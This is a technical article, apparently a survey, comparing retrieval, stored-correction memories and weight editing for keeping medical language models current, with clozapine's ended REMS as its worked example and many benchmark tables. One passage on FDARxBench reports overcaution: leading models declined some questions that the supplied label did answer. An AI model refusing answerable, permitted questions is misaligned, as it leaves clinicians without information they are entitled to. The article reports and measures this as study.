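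The best passages go into the prompt along with the question. Lewis and colleagues supplied ten, told the model to use nothing else and gave it a fixed reply for cases where none was relevant. Asked whether a pharmacist must check a blood count before dispensing clozapine, the hospital's system should answer that this requirement ended on 13 June 2025 but that prescribers should keep testing. It should cite FDA's notice for the first part and the label, with its version and section, for the second. (A model can also attach a citation that does not support its answer.)

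### Old versions and lost exceptions

Neither kind of search can detect whether a rule is still in force. If the old label stays in the index without an end date, its passage on pharmacists' checks will closely match a question about those checks, and the model will probably repeat the passage.

Deleting old labels solves only part of the problem. When a regulator drops a requirement, the new label may omit it without a notice that it has ended. A system that holds only current labels may find nothing relevant, so the model either declines to answer or answers from its training. The index therefore needs FDA's announcements too.

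A label file gives the date it took effect but not the date it will lapse, so recording end dates takes work. When a new version arrives with the same set-id, a program can set the old version's end date automatically. An announcement that overrides part of a label has no such link to the label, so someone has to record the connection. A single web page can also mix old and new rules, as FDA's clozapine page did. Splitting that page into passages could leave the old description of the REMS on its own, with nothing to mark it as outdated.

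Splitting can also separate a rule from its exceptions. If one passage states that pharmacists need no blood count and another that prescribers should keep testing, a search that returns only the first could make a reader think testing has ended. Layout can also change the apparent scope of a rule. In one British guideline on thyroid tests, an instruction below a two-item list applies to both groups in the list, adults with a suspected pituitary problem and children. Lewis and colleagues used a language model as a grader, and it applied the instruction only to children and marked a correct answer as partly unsupported.

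### Two systems in use on official documents

FDA researchers have built AskFDALabel, a retrieval system for drug labels, which Wu, Fang and colleagues (2025) describe and test in *Leveraging FDA Labeling Documents and Large Language Model to Enhance Annotation*. A language model extracts the drug's name from the question and selects a template for the task. A database query then fetches the most recently revised label, giving priority to prescription drugs and single-ingredient products. The researchers chose an exact query over search by meaning because an exact query returns the stored record itself rather than a similar one. The language model then reads the relevant sections, and the output shows the set-id of the label it used.

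At the time, the FDA did not allow staff to use externally hosted models such as ChatGPT for regulatory review, so the team ran Meta's Llama 3.1 on its own machines. The system's design lets the agency replace the model without rebuilding the document store.

In one test, the system judged from the labels of 211 drugs whether each posed a risk of liver injury. It agreed with human experts on 153 of the 154 drugs they had classed as a risk and on 44 of the other 57. This gives an F1 score of 95.6, but the published figure is 97.8 because the researchers rechecked the 14 disagreements and counted the system's answer as correct in seven. In four of those seven, the label had changed since the experts read it. Metronidazole's label, for example, gained liver information in 2024, after the cutoff for Llama 3.1's training data. The system picked up this information from the new label without any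 update to the model's weights.

The one missed risk was clotrimazole, an antifungal. The fixed query could not filter by route, so it returned the newest label, which was for a product applied to the skin, while the experts wanted products taken by mouth or injection. In another test, the system listed side effects from 200 labels with an F1 of 91.1 when the researchers supplied the text. When it had to fetch the newest labels itself, it could process only 188 of the drugs and scored 85.9. Some of the drop may be due to retrieval errors, and some to new side effects missing from the older reference lists. These tests cover classification and extraction, narrower tasks than answering a clinician's questions.

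Lewis and colleagues came closer to that with a system that searches guidelines from NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England. They downloaded 300 guidelines on 16 July 2025, split them into 10,195 passages and tested the search on 7,901 questions.

| Search method | Right passage ranked first | Right passage in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords (BM25) | 48.2% | 88.7% |
| Meaning (Voyage-3-Large) | 71.8% | 98.5% |
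| Both combined | 69.9% | 98.9% |
| Both combined, then reranked | 81.0% | 99.1% |

The reranker did more than the combination to put the right passage first. The search probably looks better in these results than it is, because a small OpenAI model wrote each question from the passage that the system then had to find. Xiong and colleagues found that keyword search beat two methods of searching by meaning on FDA labels, so a developer would have to test both kinds of search on the documents in question.

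The researchers then asked several models 70 curated questions and measured faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the source text supports. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 34.8% without retrieval and 99.5% with it, while GPT-4.1 scored 59.6% and 99.3%. Seven clinicians rated GPT-4.1's answers 98.7% accurate, but on average each judged one of its 70 answers unsafe, and three of o4-mini's. The unsafe answers mostly left out important details, such as some of the criteria for cancer screening. Faithfulness does not measure such omissions, because an incomplete answer may consist entirely of supported claims.

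Each question drew on a single guideline, and the researchers did not test whether the system declines questions it cannot answer from the guidelines. Each answer took about 5 to 10 seconds and cost roughly 1.5 cents.

### A curated index or the open web

A model that works as an agent can instead search the web and decide which pages to read. It needs no index and can find an announcement on the day a regulator publishes it, whereas the NICE system would contain nothing published after 16 July 2025 until someone updated it. But the open web contains many outdated pages on the clozapine REMS, along with rules from other countries. An agent has to judge each of these pages as it finds it, whereas the operator of a curated index can exclude them in advance.

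In a limited comparison, Lewis and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4 search only NICE's website. Its faithfulness was 88.3%, compared with 58.9% from memory and 99.1% with the curated index. The website and the index both contain NICE's material, so much of the difference between them probably comes from how the passages were prepared and selected. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and newer agents may search better.

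*FDARxBench* tests more recent models on 700 FDA drug labels. Xiong and colleagues, some of whom work at the FDA, used a language model to write more than 17,000 questions and filtered them using criteria from the agency's assessors. They gave the models no label, the whole label, or only the passages the question came from. The table shows the share of correct answers for four of the ten models.

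| Model | One-section questions: no label | Whole label | Right passage | Two-section questions: no label | Whole label | Right passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29.2% | 54.1% | 81.7% | 45.2% | 41.7% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.3% | 54.6% | 81.0% | 51.5% | 46.1% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus | 36.9% | 56.2% | 79.4% | 39.3% | 42.7% | 72.8% |
| Llama 70B | 23.7% | 52.6% | 79.7% | 39.3% | 42.2% | 68.0% |

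With the right passage, GPT-5.2 answered nearly three times as many one-section questions correctly as it did from memory. Giving it the whole label helped much less, and on questions that combined two sections, both GPT models did worse with the whole label than without it. Excessive caution may be one reason, since the leading models declined almost every unanswerable question but also some that the label did answer. A hospital therefore still has reason to split labels into passages and rank them, even if its model can take in a whole label. The benchmark does not test whether a model can find the current label by itself, and stronger models have come out since.

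### What medical products do

Two leading products for doctors, UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence, both rely on retrieval. According to Wolters Kluwer's *A measured approach to evaluating AI at the point of care*, the company restricts UpToDate Expert AI to UpToDate, its own medical reference work. The system searches in several steps and is designed not to answer if it finds nothing relevant. Clinicians write and regularly update the content, according to Wolters Kluwer's *UpToDate Clinical Intelligence Model*, and the company has since announced the addition of its drug reference, Lexidrug. Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer jumps into the AI market* reports the company's claim that closing the product off from the wider web eliminates the chance of hallucination (invented content). The company's own evaluation paper makes a more cautious claim, presenting grounded answers as a design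 aim.

OpenEvidence draws on a wider collection of research papers, clinical guidelines, regulatory documents and reference works. Its *Why Was This Source Cited?* describes labels that mark cited sources as highly relevant, from a top journal or new research. None of these labels shows whether a rule is in force. On the clozapine REMS, FDA's notice is more authoritative than any journal article, however prestigious or recent.

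Neither product therefore quite matches the advocates' ideal of treating the regulator's text as the authority. UpToDate gives readers its editors' account of a rule. The editors can explain what a change means for patients, but the system will give the old rule until they revise the entry.

A curated collection does not guarantee better answers. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* summarizes a 2026 comparison in *Nature Medicine* in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed the two clinical AI tools tested on every evaluation, including real questions that clinicians rated. The study compared complete products, so the gap may reflect stronger underlying models rather than poorer sources.

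## The case for storing corrections beside the model

The hospital in Ohio would index whole drug labels, although only a few sentences in them contradict what its model learned. A correction memory stores just those changes and applies each one only to the questions whose answers it should affect, which are called its scope.

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, argue that weight editing uses a single change to the weights to determine both when an answer should change and what it should change to. A memory can handle these two problems separately, and it can be very small. Theirs uses about 3 kilobytes per correction.

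The main designs differ in how far the correction reaches into the model.

| System | What it stores | What happens when a question matches |
|---|---|---|
| SCR | A sentence | The sentence goes into the prompt |
| SERAC | A question and its new answer | A second model answers |
| GRACE | A key, a replacement vector and a radius | The vector replaces one layer's output |
| WISE | An edited copy of one weight matrix | The copy takes over from the original |
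| MEMOIR | An extra weight matrix and a fingerprint of each edit | The extra matrix adds to the original's output |

### A sentence in the prompt or a second model

Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), which *Knowledge Updating?* proposes as a replacement for weight editing, is the method closest to retrieval. It first searches by meaning for the stored statements most similar to the question. The model then picks the statement that best matches the question, or replies that none is relevant. The chosen statement goes into a second prompt as an "updated fact". If no statement fits, the model gets the question alone.

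The model has to check relevance because similarity doesn't reliably show whether a correction applies to a question. A question about clozapine's starting dose closely resembles a correction about dispensing clozapine, but the correction should not affect the answer. SCR had a better average score than all ten editing methods in the comparison, but it requires a search and an extra call to the model for every question.

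SERAC, the system Mitchell and colleagues built, stores corrections outside the main model. A small network called a scope classifier estimates the probability that each stored correction applies to a user's question. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a second model reads the question and the highest-scoring correction, then answers. Otherwise the main model answers. SERAC doesn't need access to the main model's weights, so it could work with a closed model.

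When the researchers gave the matching correction to the main model as text, it answered only 49% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 99% for the second model. But that main model had 770 million weights, and current models are much better at using text in their prompts, so the reason for a second model is now weaker. The second model was also smaller than the main one, so a hospital using the same arrangement would send its questions about changed rules to the weaker model.

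Most of SERAC's errors came from judging scope. On a harder test set, the second model could answer 98.7% of the difficult in-scope questions, but the classifier recognized only 85.5% of them as in scope. In a fact-checking test, it wrongly applied corrections to 29% of the claims that looked relevant but weren't. Numbers are especially difficult. A classifier that encodes the correction and the question separately may barely distinguish 105,000 deaths from 111,000. With this kind of classifier, SERAC changed 25% of the answers that should have stayed the same, compared with 7% when the classifier read both texts together. Drug labels contain many such near-identical statements, including the neutrophil thresholds for stopping and resuming clozapine.

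### How wide should a correction be?

Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, put the memory inside the model. GRACE attaches a list of entries to one layer. Each entry has a key, which is the vector that reaches the layer at the end of the question used for the update. It also has a value, a replacement for the layer's output, which a program finds in 100 small steps, much as ROME does. The third part is a radius, which sets how close another question must be for the entry to apply. If h is the new question's vector, k the nearest key and ε that key's radius, the layer returns

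the stored value if d(h, k) < ε, and its normal output otherwise,

where d is the straight-line distance between the two vectors.

Suppose the update uses the question "Must a US pharmacist check a blood count before dispensing clozapine?", with the new answer "no". If a pharmacist asks, "Does a US pharmacy need a neutrophil result before handing over clozapine?", the answer should also be "no". If a doctor asks, "Should a US prescriber still order blood counts for clozapine?", the answer should be "yes". If the pharmacist's question lies at a distance of 4 from the key and the doctor's at 6 (invented figures), the radius determines whether each one gets the stored "no".

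| Radius | Pharmacist's question (distance 4) | Doctor's question (distance 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 3, too narrow | Missed, so the old rule may return | Left alone |
| 5 | Corrected | Left alone |
| 7, too wide | Corrected | Wrongly gets the replacement for "no" |

If the distances were the other way round, no radius would work for both questions.

A developer might try to protect the doctor's question by adding it as a second entry with the answer "yes". When two entries with different answers would overlap, GRACE sets both radii to half the distance between their keys. If both radii started at 5, they would shrink to 3, and the pharmacist's question would no longer match the first entry. (When the answers are the same, GRACE widens the existing entry instead.)

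Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, observed this shrinkage in practice. GRACE missed most rewordings whether the radius started at 1, 3, 10 or 500, because conflicts between entries quickly reduced it. They suggest that in a model that reads from left to right, the last token's vector poorly summarizes a question's meaning. GRACE had done better in its original tests on T5, whose encoder reads the whole question in both directions. There, 137 entries were enough for 1,000 corrections.

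### Side weights with a gate

WISE stores corrections in a copy of one weight matrix from a late layer. Training changes only the copy. For each question, the system measures how much the layer's output would differ between the copy and the original:

‖a(W′ − W)‖

Here a is the matrix's input vector, W is the original matrix, and W′ is the copy. Training raises this number for corrected questions and lowers it for unrelated ones. The system uses the copy whenever the number exceeds the lowest value recorded for any correction, so a single correction with a low value lowers the threshold for all of them.

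To limit interference, WISE divides the corrections into groups, trains each group on a random 20% of the copied weights, and then merges the results. The merged version adds 0.64% to the number of weights and about 3% to the answering time, no matter how many corrections it holds.

*MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) adds an extra matrix whose weights all start at zero. In the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, each correction changes 4,096 of the matrix's 14,336 columns. To choose them, the program averages the question's internal vectors over all its tokens, picks the strongest entries, and shuffles their positions in a fixed way to spread the corrections out. The list of chosen columns also serves as a fingerprint. The program computes a fingerprint for each new question and finds the stored one with the most columns in common. If the overlap is large enough, it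 activates that correction's columns; otherwise, the extra matrix stays off.

The researchers tested all three systems on Llama 3, adding corrections one at a time.

| System | Reliability after 1,000 | Generalization | Locality | Reliability after 15,000 | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 100% | 37% | 100% | 99% | 28% | 100% |
| WISE | 66% | 64% | 100% | 43% | 41% | 100% |
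| MEMOIR | 94% | 85% | 100% | 87% | 78% | 98% |

MEMOIR offers the best balance here. Its locality after 1,000 corrections fell to 68% without the matching step, so it depends heavily on that step. But the locality questions were easy. In one example, the correction concerns an Antarctic island and the unrelated question is who wins football's golden boot after a tie. *MedKIT* (2026) addresses a harder medical case and includes 6,196 updates on cancer treatments for testing methods such as GRACE and MEMOIR.

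The WISE results also depend on the test. When WISE's developers scored each word of an answer, they gave the model the correct words before it. *Knowledge Updating?* made models write the whole answer themselves, as they would for a user. In that test, WISE's reliability on a version of Llama 2 was 30%, compared with 77% to 98% in the original tests, and only about 30% of tokens went through the correct set of weights.

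### MedREK and similar medical terms

Medical facts are hard to match because many have nearly the same wording. Xia, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MedREK*, demonstrate this with RECIPE, an earlier system that finds stored corrections and turns them into prompts. When they asked which drug interacts with clofedanol, RECIPE found the entry for camostat, a different drug, and its answer, ozanezumab. As they added more corrections, up to 51% of the entries had a key with a cosine similarity above 0.6 to at least one other key. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1.)

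Their own system, *MedREK*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It builds each key from the subject and relation alone, such as "clozapine" and "pharmacist's blood-count check", because the answer would add words that a question doesn't contain. The language model RoBERTa turns keys and questions into vectors, and a small network then processes both in the same way so that they can be compared directly.

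MedREK has no fixed radius. It compares the question's vector q with the nearest key k and with a learned reference vector p, called a prototype, and applies the correction only if

q · k > q · p

The threshold therefore varies with the question. Training moves relevant questions closer to their keys and unrelated ones closer to the prototype.

A second network encodes the whole correction, including the new answer, as a learned prompt. This is a short series of vectors that the system puts before the question, where the vectors for ordinary words would go. MedREK uses three or eight vectors, depending on the benchmark. They can steer the model without changing its weights, but a person can't read them as text.

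Earlier tests of medical editing changed one fact at a time, so the researchers built MedVersa, a benchmark with batches of up to 100 updates. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite a collection of multiple-choice medical questions covering 20 subjects. One update changes the treatment for multiple carboxylase deficiency from biotin, the right answer, to thiamine, a wrong one. The reworded question asks about its "therapeutic management". The locality question comes from the same medical subject, in this case paediatrics, and asks when infants start to make purposeful movements.

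The main comparison used Meditron-7B, a medical model with 7 billion weights. MEND edits a model's weights, using a trained network to compute each change.

| Method, with 100 updates | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND (weight editing) | 26.1% | 26.3% | 61.4% |
| MEMIT (weight editing) | 70.3% | 49.2% | 89.7% |
| RECIPE (correction memory) | 57.9% | 57.4% | 84.2% |
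| MedREK (correction memory) | 74.5% | 70.5% | 99.5% |

MedREK's lead over MEMIT is small on the original questions but large on rewordings. It also disturbs far fewer other answers. MEMIT's locality fell from 99.4% after one update to 89.7% after 100, while MedREK's barely changed. In HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, another medical model, locality with 100 updates was 99.1% for MedREK and 79.5% for MEMIT. Adding one correction took 0.012 seconds with MedREK and 18 seconds with MEMIT, not counting the time needed to train MedREK beforehand.

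MedREK sometimes retrieved the right correction but still gave the wrong answer. On MedCF++, a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark, it found the correct entry for 99.7% of the original questions but scored only 78% for reliability. The learned prompts evidently failed to change some answers. MedREK also retrieved a correction for 5% to 7% of questions on each of three kinds of unrelated question, when it should have retrieved none. Many of these answers stayed the same, since locality was around 97% to 98%, but a wrong match could still be dangerous when the correction removes a safety requirement.

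MedVersa also leaves out much of what makes regulated facts difficult. The new answers are deliberately false and have no dates or countries. A question about infants' movements is much less related to an enzyme deficiency than the doctor's question about clozapine is to the pharmacist's. The tests stop at 100 updates, fewer than the FDA's product approvals for 2025, and do not measure ripple effects. The researchers trained MedREK on examples from the same benchmarks and did not compare it with a system that puts the correction in the prompt as ordinary text. Their results therefore support using a memory rather than the weight editors they tested, but do not show that learned prompts are better than SCR.

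### Separate entries, but someone has to write them

As with retrieval, a developer can replace or delete one correction in a correction memory such as SCR, SERAC or MedREK and keep the others, because each correction is a separate entry. A developer can also delete a GRACE entry, but this does not restore a neighbour's radius after a split. Corrections stored in side weights are harder to separate. WISE merges its corrections, and two MEMOIR corrections would share about 1,170 columns if the program chose their columns at random.

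Storing corrections beside the model shares a disadvantage with weight editing, because someone has to turn the official text into short corrections. A summary of the clozapine decision by ASCP, a US society for psychopharmacology, shows the difficulty. It uses separate sentences for the end of the pharmacists' check, the advice to keep testing, and prescribers' freedom to decide based on the individual patient's welfare. Storing only the first would lose the other two, but storing all three separately would require the system to choose between very similar entries, which SERAC and GRACE have trouble doing.

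An SCR statement can include the date, country and exceptions, and the system could filter statements as a retrieval system filters passages. But a correction memory covers only changes someone has recorded. If an entry is missing, the model answers from its old weights, and the reader gets no warning. A retrieval system restricted to official documents can decline to answer instead. A developer could reduce this risk by storing passages from the current label in place of short corrections, but SCR would then be ordinary retrieval with a relevance check.

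## Whether a new fact reaches its consequences

When the clozapine REMS ended, the correct US answers to questions about enrolment, pharmacists' checks and reports to the programme changed, but the boxed warning and the advice to keep testing stayed in place. A person who hears that the programme has ended can work out most of this. A language model that has learned the same fact may repeat it correctly and still advise a pharmacist to check the patient's enrolment.

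Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) called such follow-on changes ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. If an edit δ changes the triple (e, r, o) to (e, r, o′), its ripple effect, R(δ), is the set of other triples the model must add, change or delete to match the world after the edit. The size of this set, |R(δ)|, is the edit's severity, which tends to be higher for well-known subjects.

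They devised six kinds of test. The table applies them to clozapine and to Blujepa, the antibiotic that gained a second use in 2025.

| Kind of test | Question after the update | Right answer | Should the update change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical rule | Must a new US patient enrol in the clozapine REMS? | No | Yes |
| Two steps, starting from the new fact | Which bacterium causes the disease that FDA added to Blujepa's uses after urinary tract infections? | *Neisseria gonorrhoeae* | Yes |
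| Two steps, ending at the new fact | Must a US pharmacist check a blood count for the drug that doctors use when other schizophrenia drugs have failed? | No | Yes |
| Another name | Must a US pharmacist check a blood count before dispensing Clozaril? | No | Yes |
| Other items on a list | Is Blujepa still approved for urinary tract infections? | Yes | No |
| Other facts about the subject | How often should a US patient in the third month of clozapine have a blood test? | Weekly | No |

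### Early tests of ripple effects

Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark, RippleEdits, from 4,000 edits to facts in Wikidata. Half the edits used real recent facts and half used invented ones, and each edit came with about 19 to 27 questions on average. They scored only successful edits, and only questions the model could answer before the edit.

Even so, the three weight editors they tried (ROME, MEMIT and MEND) averaged between 38% and 66%, depending on the model. The edited models rarely had trouble with another name for the subject, but they often failed at inference. After ROME edits, GPT-J passed 53.8% of the logical tests about randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% of those about popular ones, which is discouraging for a drug as widely discussed as clozapine.

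Later papers disagree about which kind of inference is hardest. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) identifies two-step questions, while *ChainEdit* (2025) identifies logical rules. The original results suggest that the answer depends on the editor. In GPT-2, ROME did worse on logical rules (26.5%) than on two-step questions (about 38%), while MEND did worse on two-step questions (17% or less) than on logical rules (39.1%).

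The best method in the study put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that" and before the question, and left the model unedited. It beat ROME by more than 10 points in GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, and by 29 points in LLaMA, which has 7 billion. In a sample of LLaMA's failures, 34.5% of those after a ROME edit were wrong or unrelated answers, compared with 18% of those with the fact in the prompt. With the fact in the prompt, LLaMA more often declined to answer, which is usually the safer failure in a medical setting.

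*MQuAKE* (2023) is a benchmark of questions that chain several facts together. On its set of real-world changes, every method except fine-tuning made GPT-J recall the new facts almost perfectly. But the edited models did much worse on the chained questions than the unedited model had before the changes. Performance fell further as the researchers made more edits at once.

The edited models did substantially better when prompted to write out their reasoning step by step, because each step became a simple question that the edit covered. Today's models routinely reason this way, so the early scores may understate what an edited model could do now.

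### How test settings flattered editing

RippleEdits leaves out failed edits, which matters if many edits fail. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) challenge earlier reports that nearly all edits succeed. They used editing to correct a model's wrong answers on QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions they assembled from three widely used question-answering collections. Across six methods, an edited Llama 2 model gave the right answer only 38.5% of the time, compared with about 96% in studies using the older test settings.

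To find the cause, they took 3,000 of the questions and replaced the older settings one by one with conditions closer to ordinary use. The table shows how often Llama 3 with 8 billion weights gave the new answer. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

| Test setting | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older practice | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Instructions come before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
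| The model writes every word itself | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| A grader judges the answer as a whole, not word by word | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| The model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

Under the older settings, testers gave the model the correct earlier words of the answer each time it predicted the next one, as WISE's developers did. They also cut the model's answer off at the length of the correct one. Both steps require having the correct answer in advance, which isn't available when a real user asks a question.

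The final change hurt ROME, MEMIT and WISE because edited models often gave the right answer and then kept writing. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one model answered "April 1st" and added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". A developer could trim some of this extra text. GRACE had already failed before that change, probably because the added instructions moved the question outside the radius of GRACE's stored key.

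When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one at a time, every method except a form of fine-tuning became almost unusable, with an average success rate of 9.3%. They did not test ripple effects, but their results mean that a RippleEdits score is an upper limit for real use, where many edits would fail even on the fact being edited.

### Cancer treatments in MedKIT

*MedKIT*, from September 2026, tests real medical updates in much greater detail. Its 6,196 updates come from HemOnc.org, a reference database on cancer treatment, and from studies published between 1960 and 2026. Each update compares two treatments for a condition in a particular setting. One records that the drug combination FULV is inferior to another, IFL, for colon cancer when given after surgery.

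For each update, the researchers asked the model five kinds of question. The original question was whether FULV is superior, inferior or no different to IFL. They also asked a reworded version and a reversed one, about how IFL compares with FULV. In an open question, they asked the model to compare the two treatments in its own words. Finally, they asked for treatment advice without naming either treatment, which is closest to what a doctor might ask.

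The researchers tested 12 methods on five models with 4 or 8 billion weights: Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama 3.1 and medical versions of Gemma and Llama. They used only the 283 updates from 2025 onward, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training, and applied them in 48 weekly batches, in date order. Before the updates, the models answered 35% of the original questions correctly, about the rate expected from guessing among three options.

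The table shows the change after updating, in percentage points, averaged over the five models. IKE puts examples drawn from past edits in the prompt. LoRA-Merge, O-LoRA and SEEKR continue training by adjusting small add-on matrices, and SEEKR also reuses earlier examples in training.

| Method | Original question | Reworded | Reversed | Open comparison | Treatment advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
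| **Weight editing** | | | | | |
| AlphaEdit | −10 | −17 | −18 | −59 | −21 |
| MEMIT | +21 | +12 | −5 | −59 | −19 |
| **Stored corrections** | | | | | |
| GRACE | +46 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| WISE | +14 | +7 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| MEMOIR | +60 | +51 | +14 | −1 | −2 |
| IKE | +51 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| **Continued training** | | | | | |
| LoRA-Merge | +51 | +39 | +20 | −3 | −1 |
| O-LoRA | +63 | +50 | +25 | −2 | 0 |
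| SEEKR | +64 | +51 | +27 | −1 | 0 |
| **Retrieval** | | | | | |
| Keyword search (BM25) | +11 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Search by meaning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Right evidence placed in the prompt** | | | | | |
| The study's abstract | +28 | +19 | +23 | +19 | +40 |
| The correct comparison itself | +60 | +53 | +16 | +20 | +34 |

(The paper's text gives lower averages for continued training than its full results do: 49, 36 and 19 points for the original, reworded and reversed questions. It has no separate figures for the twelfth method, an agent that refines its own searches, but reports that it behaved like the other retrieval methods.)

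No updating method produced a meaningful gain on open comparisons or treatment advice. Continued training generalized best, with gains of 20 to 27 points on reversed questions. GRACE and IKE did well on the original question, but their gains disappeared when it was reworded. The weight editors severely lowered scores on open comparisons, with a loss of 59 points from a pre-update average of 67 out of 100.

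The gains on reversed questions may also overstate how well the models understood the reversal. In the full benchmark, 43% of the updates were findings of no difference between the treatments, so reversing the question doesn't change the answer. Even with the correct comparison in the prompt, the models gained only 16 points on reversed questions, compared with 53 on reworded ones. Models of this size evidently have trouble turning "inferior" into "superior", whether they read the fact in the prompt or have learned it.

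The treatment-advice scores also need careful interpretation. GPT-4o graded these answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the grades to 0 to 100. An answer that gives no evidence either way gets a 3, or 50 after rescaling, and the models averaged 47 before any update. Many answers may therefore have recommended some third treatment both before and after the update, which would explain a change of zero even if the model no longer relied on the old comparison. The grading seems reasonable, since GPT-4o's grades for advice agreed with those of two clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other.

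When the researchers put the study's abstract in the prompt, scores for treatment advice rose by 40 points, so the task was not simply too hard. The abstract named the treatments and the question did not, which probably explains part of the gain.

### Why retrieval did badly in MedKIT

The retrieval systems searched a collection of abstracts that began with all the evidence from before 2025 and grew with each weekly batch. They put the top three results in the prompt. Keyword search returned the right evidence in its top three results for 40% of the original questions and 32% of the open comparisons, but for none of the requests for treatment advice. Search by meaning found it for 3% of those requests. When a request names only the disease and the setting, a search has little to distinguish one study from hundreds of others.

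Failed searches do not fully explain why reworded questions gained nothing from keyword search. The search found the right evidence for 49% of them, a higher rate than for the original questions. The reworded questions gained 19 points when the right abstract was in the prompt, so finding it about half the time should have helped. The researchers attribute the lack of improvement to sensitivity to wording, but that explanation doesn't fit these search results.

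They found that the search agent often retrieved the wrong trial for the right disease, or confused treatment after surgery with treatment of cancer that had spread. Sometimes it found the right study and then applied the result to the wrong treatment. A clozapine system could make similar mistakes by retrieving the Italian schedule for an American patient, or the threshold for resuming treatment instead of the one for stopping it.

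*MedKIT*'s models are small by the standards of late 2026, and a larger model would probably make better use of the evidence. The researchers also gave the right evidence to Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model, and compared it with Llama 3.1. On the questions with three fixed answers, whether the search had found the evidence mattered more than which of the two models was used. They did not test the updating methods on a model of Opus 4.1's class. In fine-tuning tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o also failed to apply many of the updates it had learned, so the gap between repeating and using a fact isn't limited to small models.

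The gap also appeared outside cancer, when the researchers repeated part of the test with Wikidata facts that change over time. MEMOIR gained 52 points on the original questions and 38 on rewordings, but lost about one point on questions that required several steps.

### Earlier updates and neighbouring facts

The researchers retested samples of earlier updates as new batches arrived, to see whether the model still drew the right consequences. They also asked about other conditions within the same group of cancers, where the answers should not have changed. The table gives the changes from the original model in percentage points, averaged over the five models. The first two columns of figures combine the original, reworded and reversed questions.

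| Method | Newest updates | Earlier updates | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | −14 | −19 | −38 |
| MEMIT | +11 | −3 | −27 |
| GRACE | +11 | +13 | 0 |
| WISE | +8 | 0 | 0 |
| MEMOIR | +47 | +17 | +2 |
| IKE | +19 | +2 | +1 |
| LoRA-Merge | +39 | +16 | −6 |
| O-LoRA | +49 | +21 | −6 |
| SEEKR | +51 | +30 | −4 |
| Keyword search | +4 | +2 | 0 |

SEEKR kept the most points but still lost about 20 of its 51. MEMOIR lost 30, surprisingly many for a system that stores corrections separately from the original weights. GRACE lost none of its gains, but these were small beyond the original wording.

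After continued training, four of the five models hardly changed on neighbouring facts, but Bio-Medical-Llama-3 lost between 21 and 31 points, depending on the method. That model also accounts for most of the decline on open comparisons. Because an average over other models is a poor guide to how a particular model will respond, a developer would need to test continued training on the model to be updated.

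In a separate test of general abilities such as factual knowledge and reasoning, AlphaEdit and MEMIT caused large losses, and continued training caused losses of roughly 4% to 5%. Retrieval caused none because it does not change the model's weights.

### Editing in the reasons

One explanation for these failures is that a bare answer gives a model nothing to reason from. In *Beyond Memorization*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) test this idea with MedEditBench, a benchmark of medical exam questions that a model had answered wrongly and new clinical scenarios that depend on the same knowledge.

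With bare answers, most methods corrected fewer than half of the original questions, and they often scored even lower on new scenarios. AlphaEdit, for example, corrected 43.9% of one set of questions in Llama 3.1 and 31.2% of the related scenarios. Some of these successes may be luck. The questions come from multiple-choice exams, and the researchers kept only those that the model had got wrong, so an edit that merely made the model guess among four options could score about 25%.

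The researchers then tried editing in explanations, or rationales, instead of bare answers. They gave the model the question, the right answer and a reference text, and asked it to write a rationale leading to the answer. Editing in these rationales raised performance by an average of 6.3% to 11.3% compared with bare answers, depending on the model. It also worked better than editing in the reference text, and the improvement held up better as more edits followed.

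For clozapine, a rationale could explain that the pharmacist's check belonged to the REMS, that the REMS has ended, and that the advice to test comes from the label and still applies. The edit would then contain both the exception and its reason. But the method improves on a low baseline, and the researchers left for future work questions that require several facts. Their scenarios test whether a model can apply an updated fact, which is only part of drawing its consequences.

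AlphaEdit did far better here than in *MedKIT*. After 100 successive edits, it preserved most of the models' general abilities, while MEMIT reduced both Llama models' scores on arithmetic and factual recall to zero. *MedKIT* made nearly three times as many edits, with a different question format and settings adapted to other models. It reports that none of the AlphaEdit settings tried on Llama 3.1 kept damage to neighbouring facts within the study's own limit. This dependence on settings is a practical problem for anyone who has to edit a model every week.

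### Corrections that the system skips

A system that stores corrections in a searchable memory can miss a correction's consequences because it never retrieves the correction. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call this edit skipping in *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition*. These systems usually break a complex question into simpler ones and search the memory for each, but the simpler questions may not match the correction's wording.

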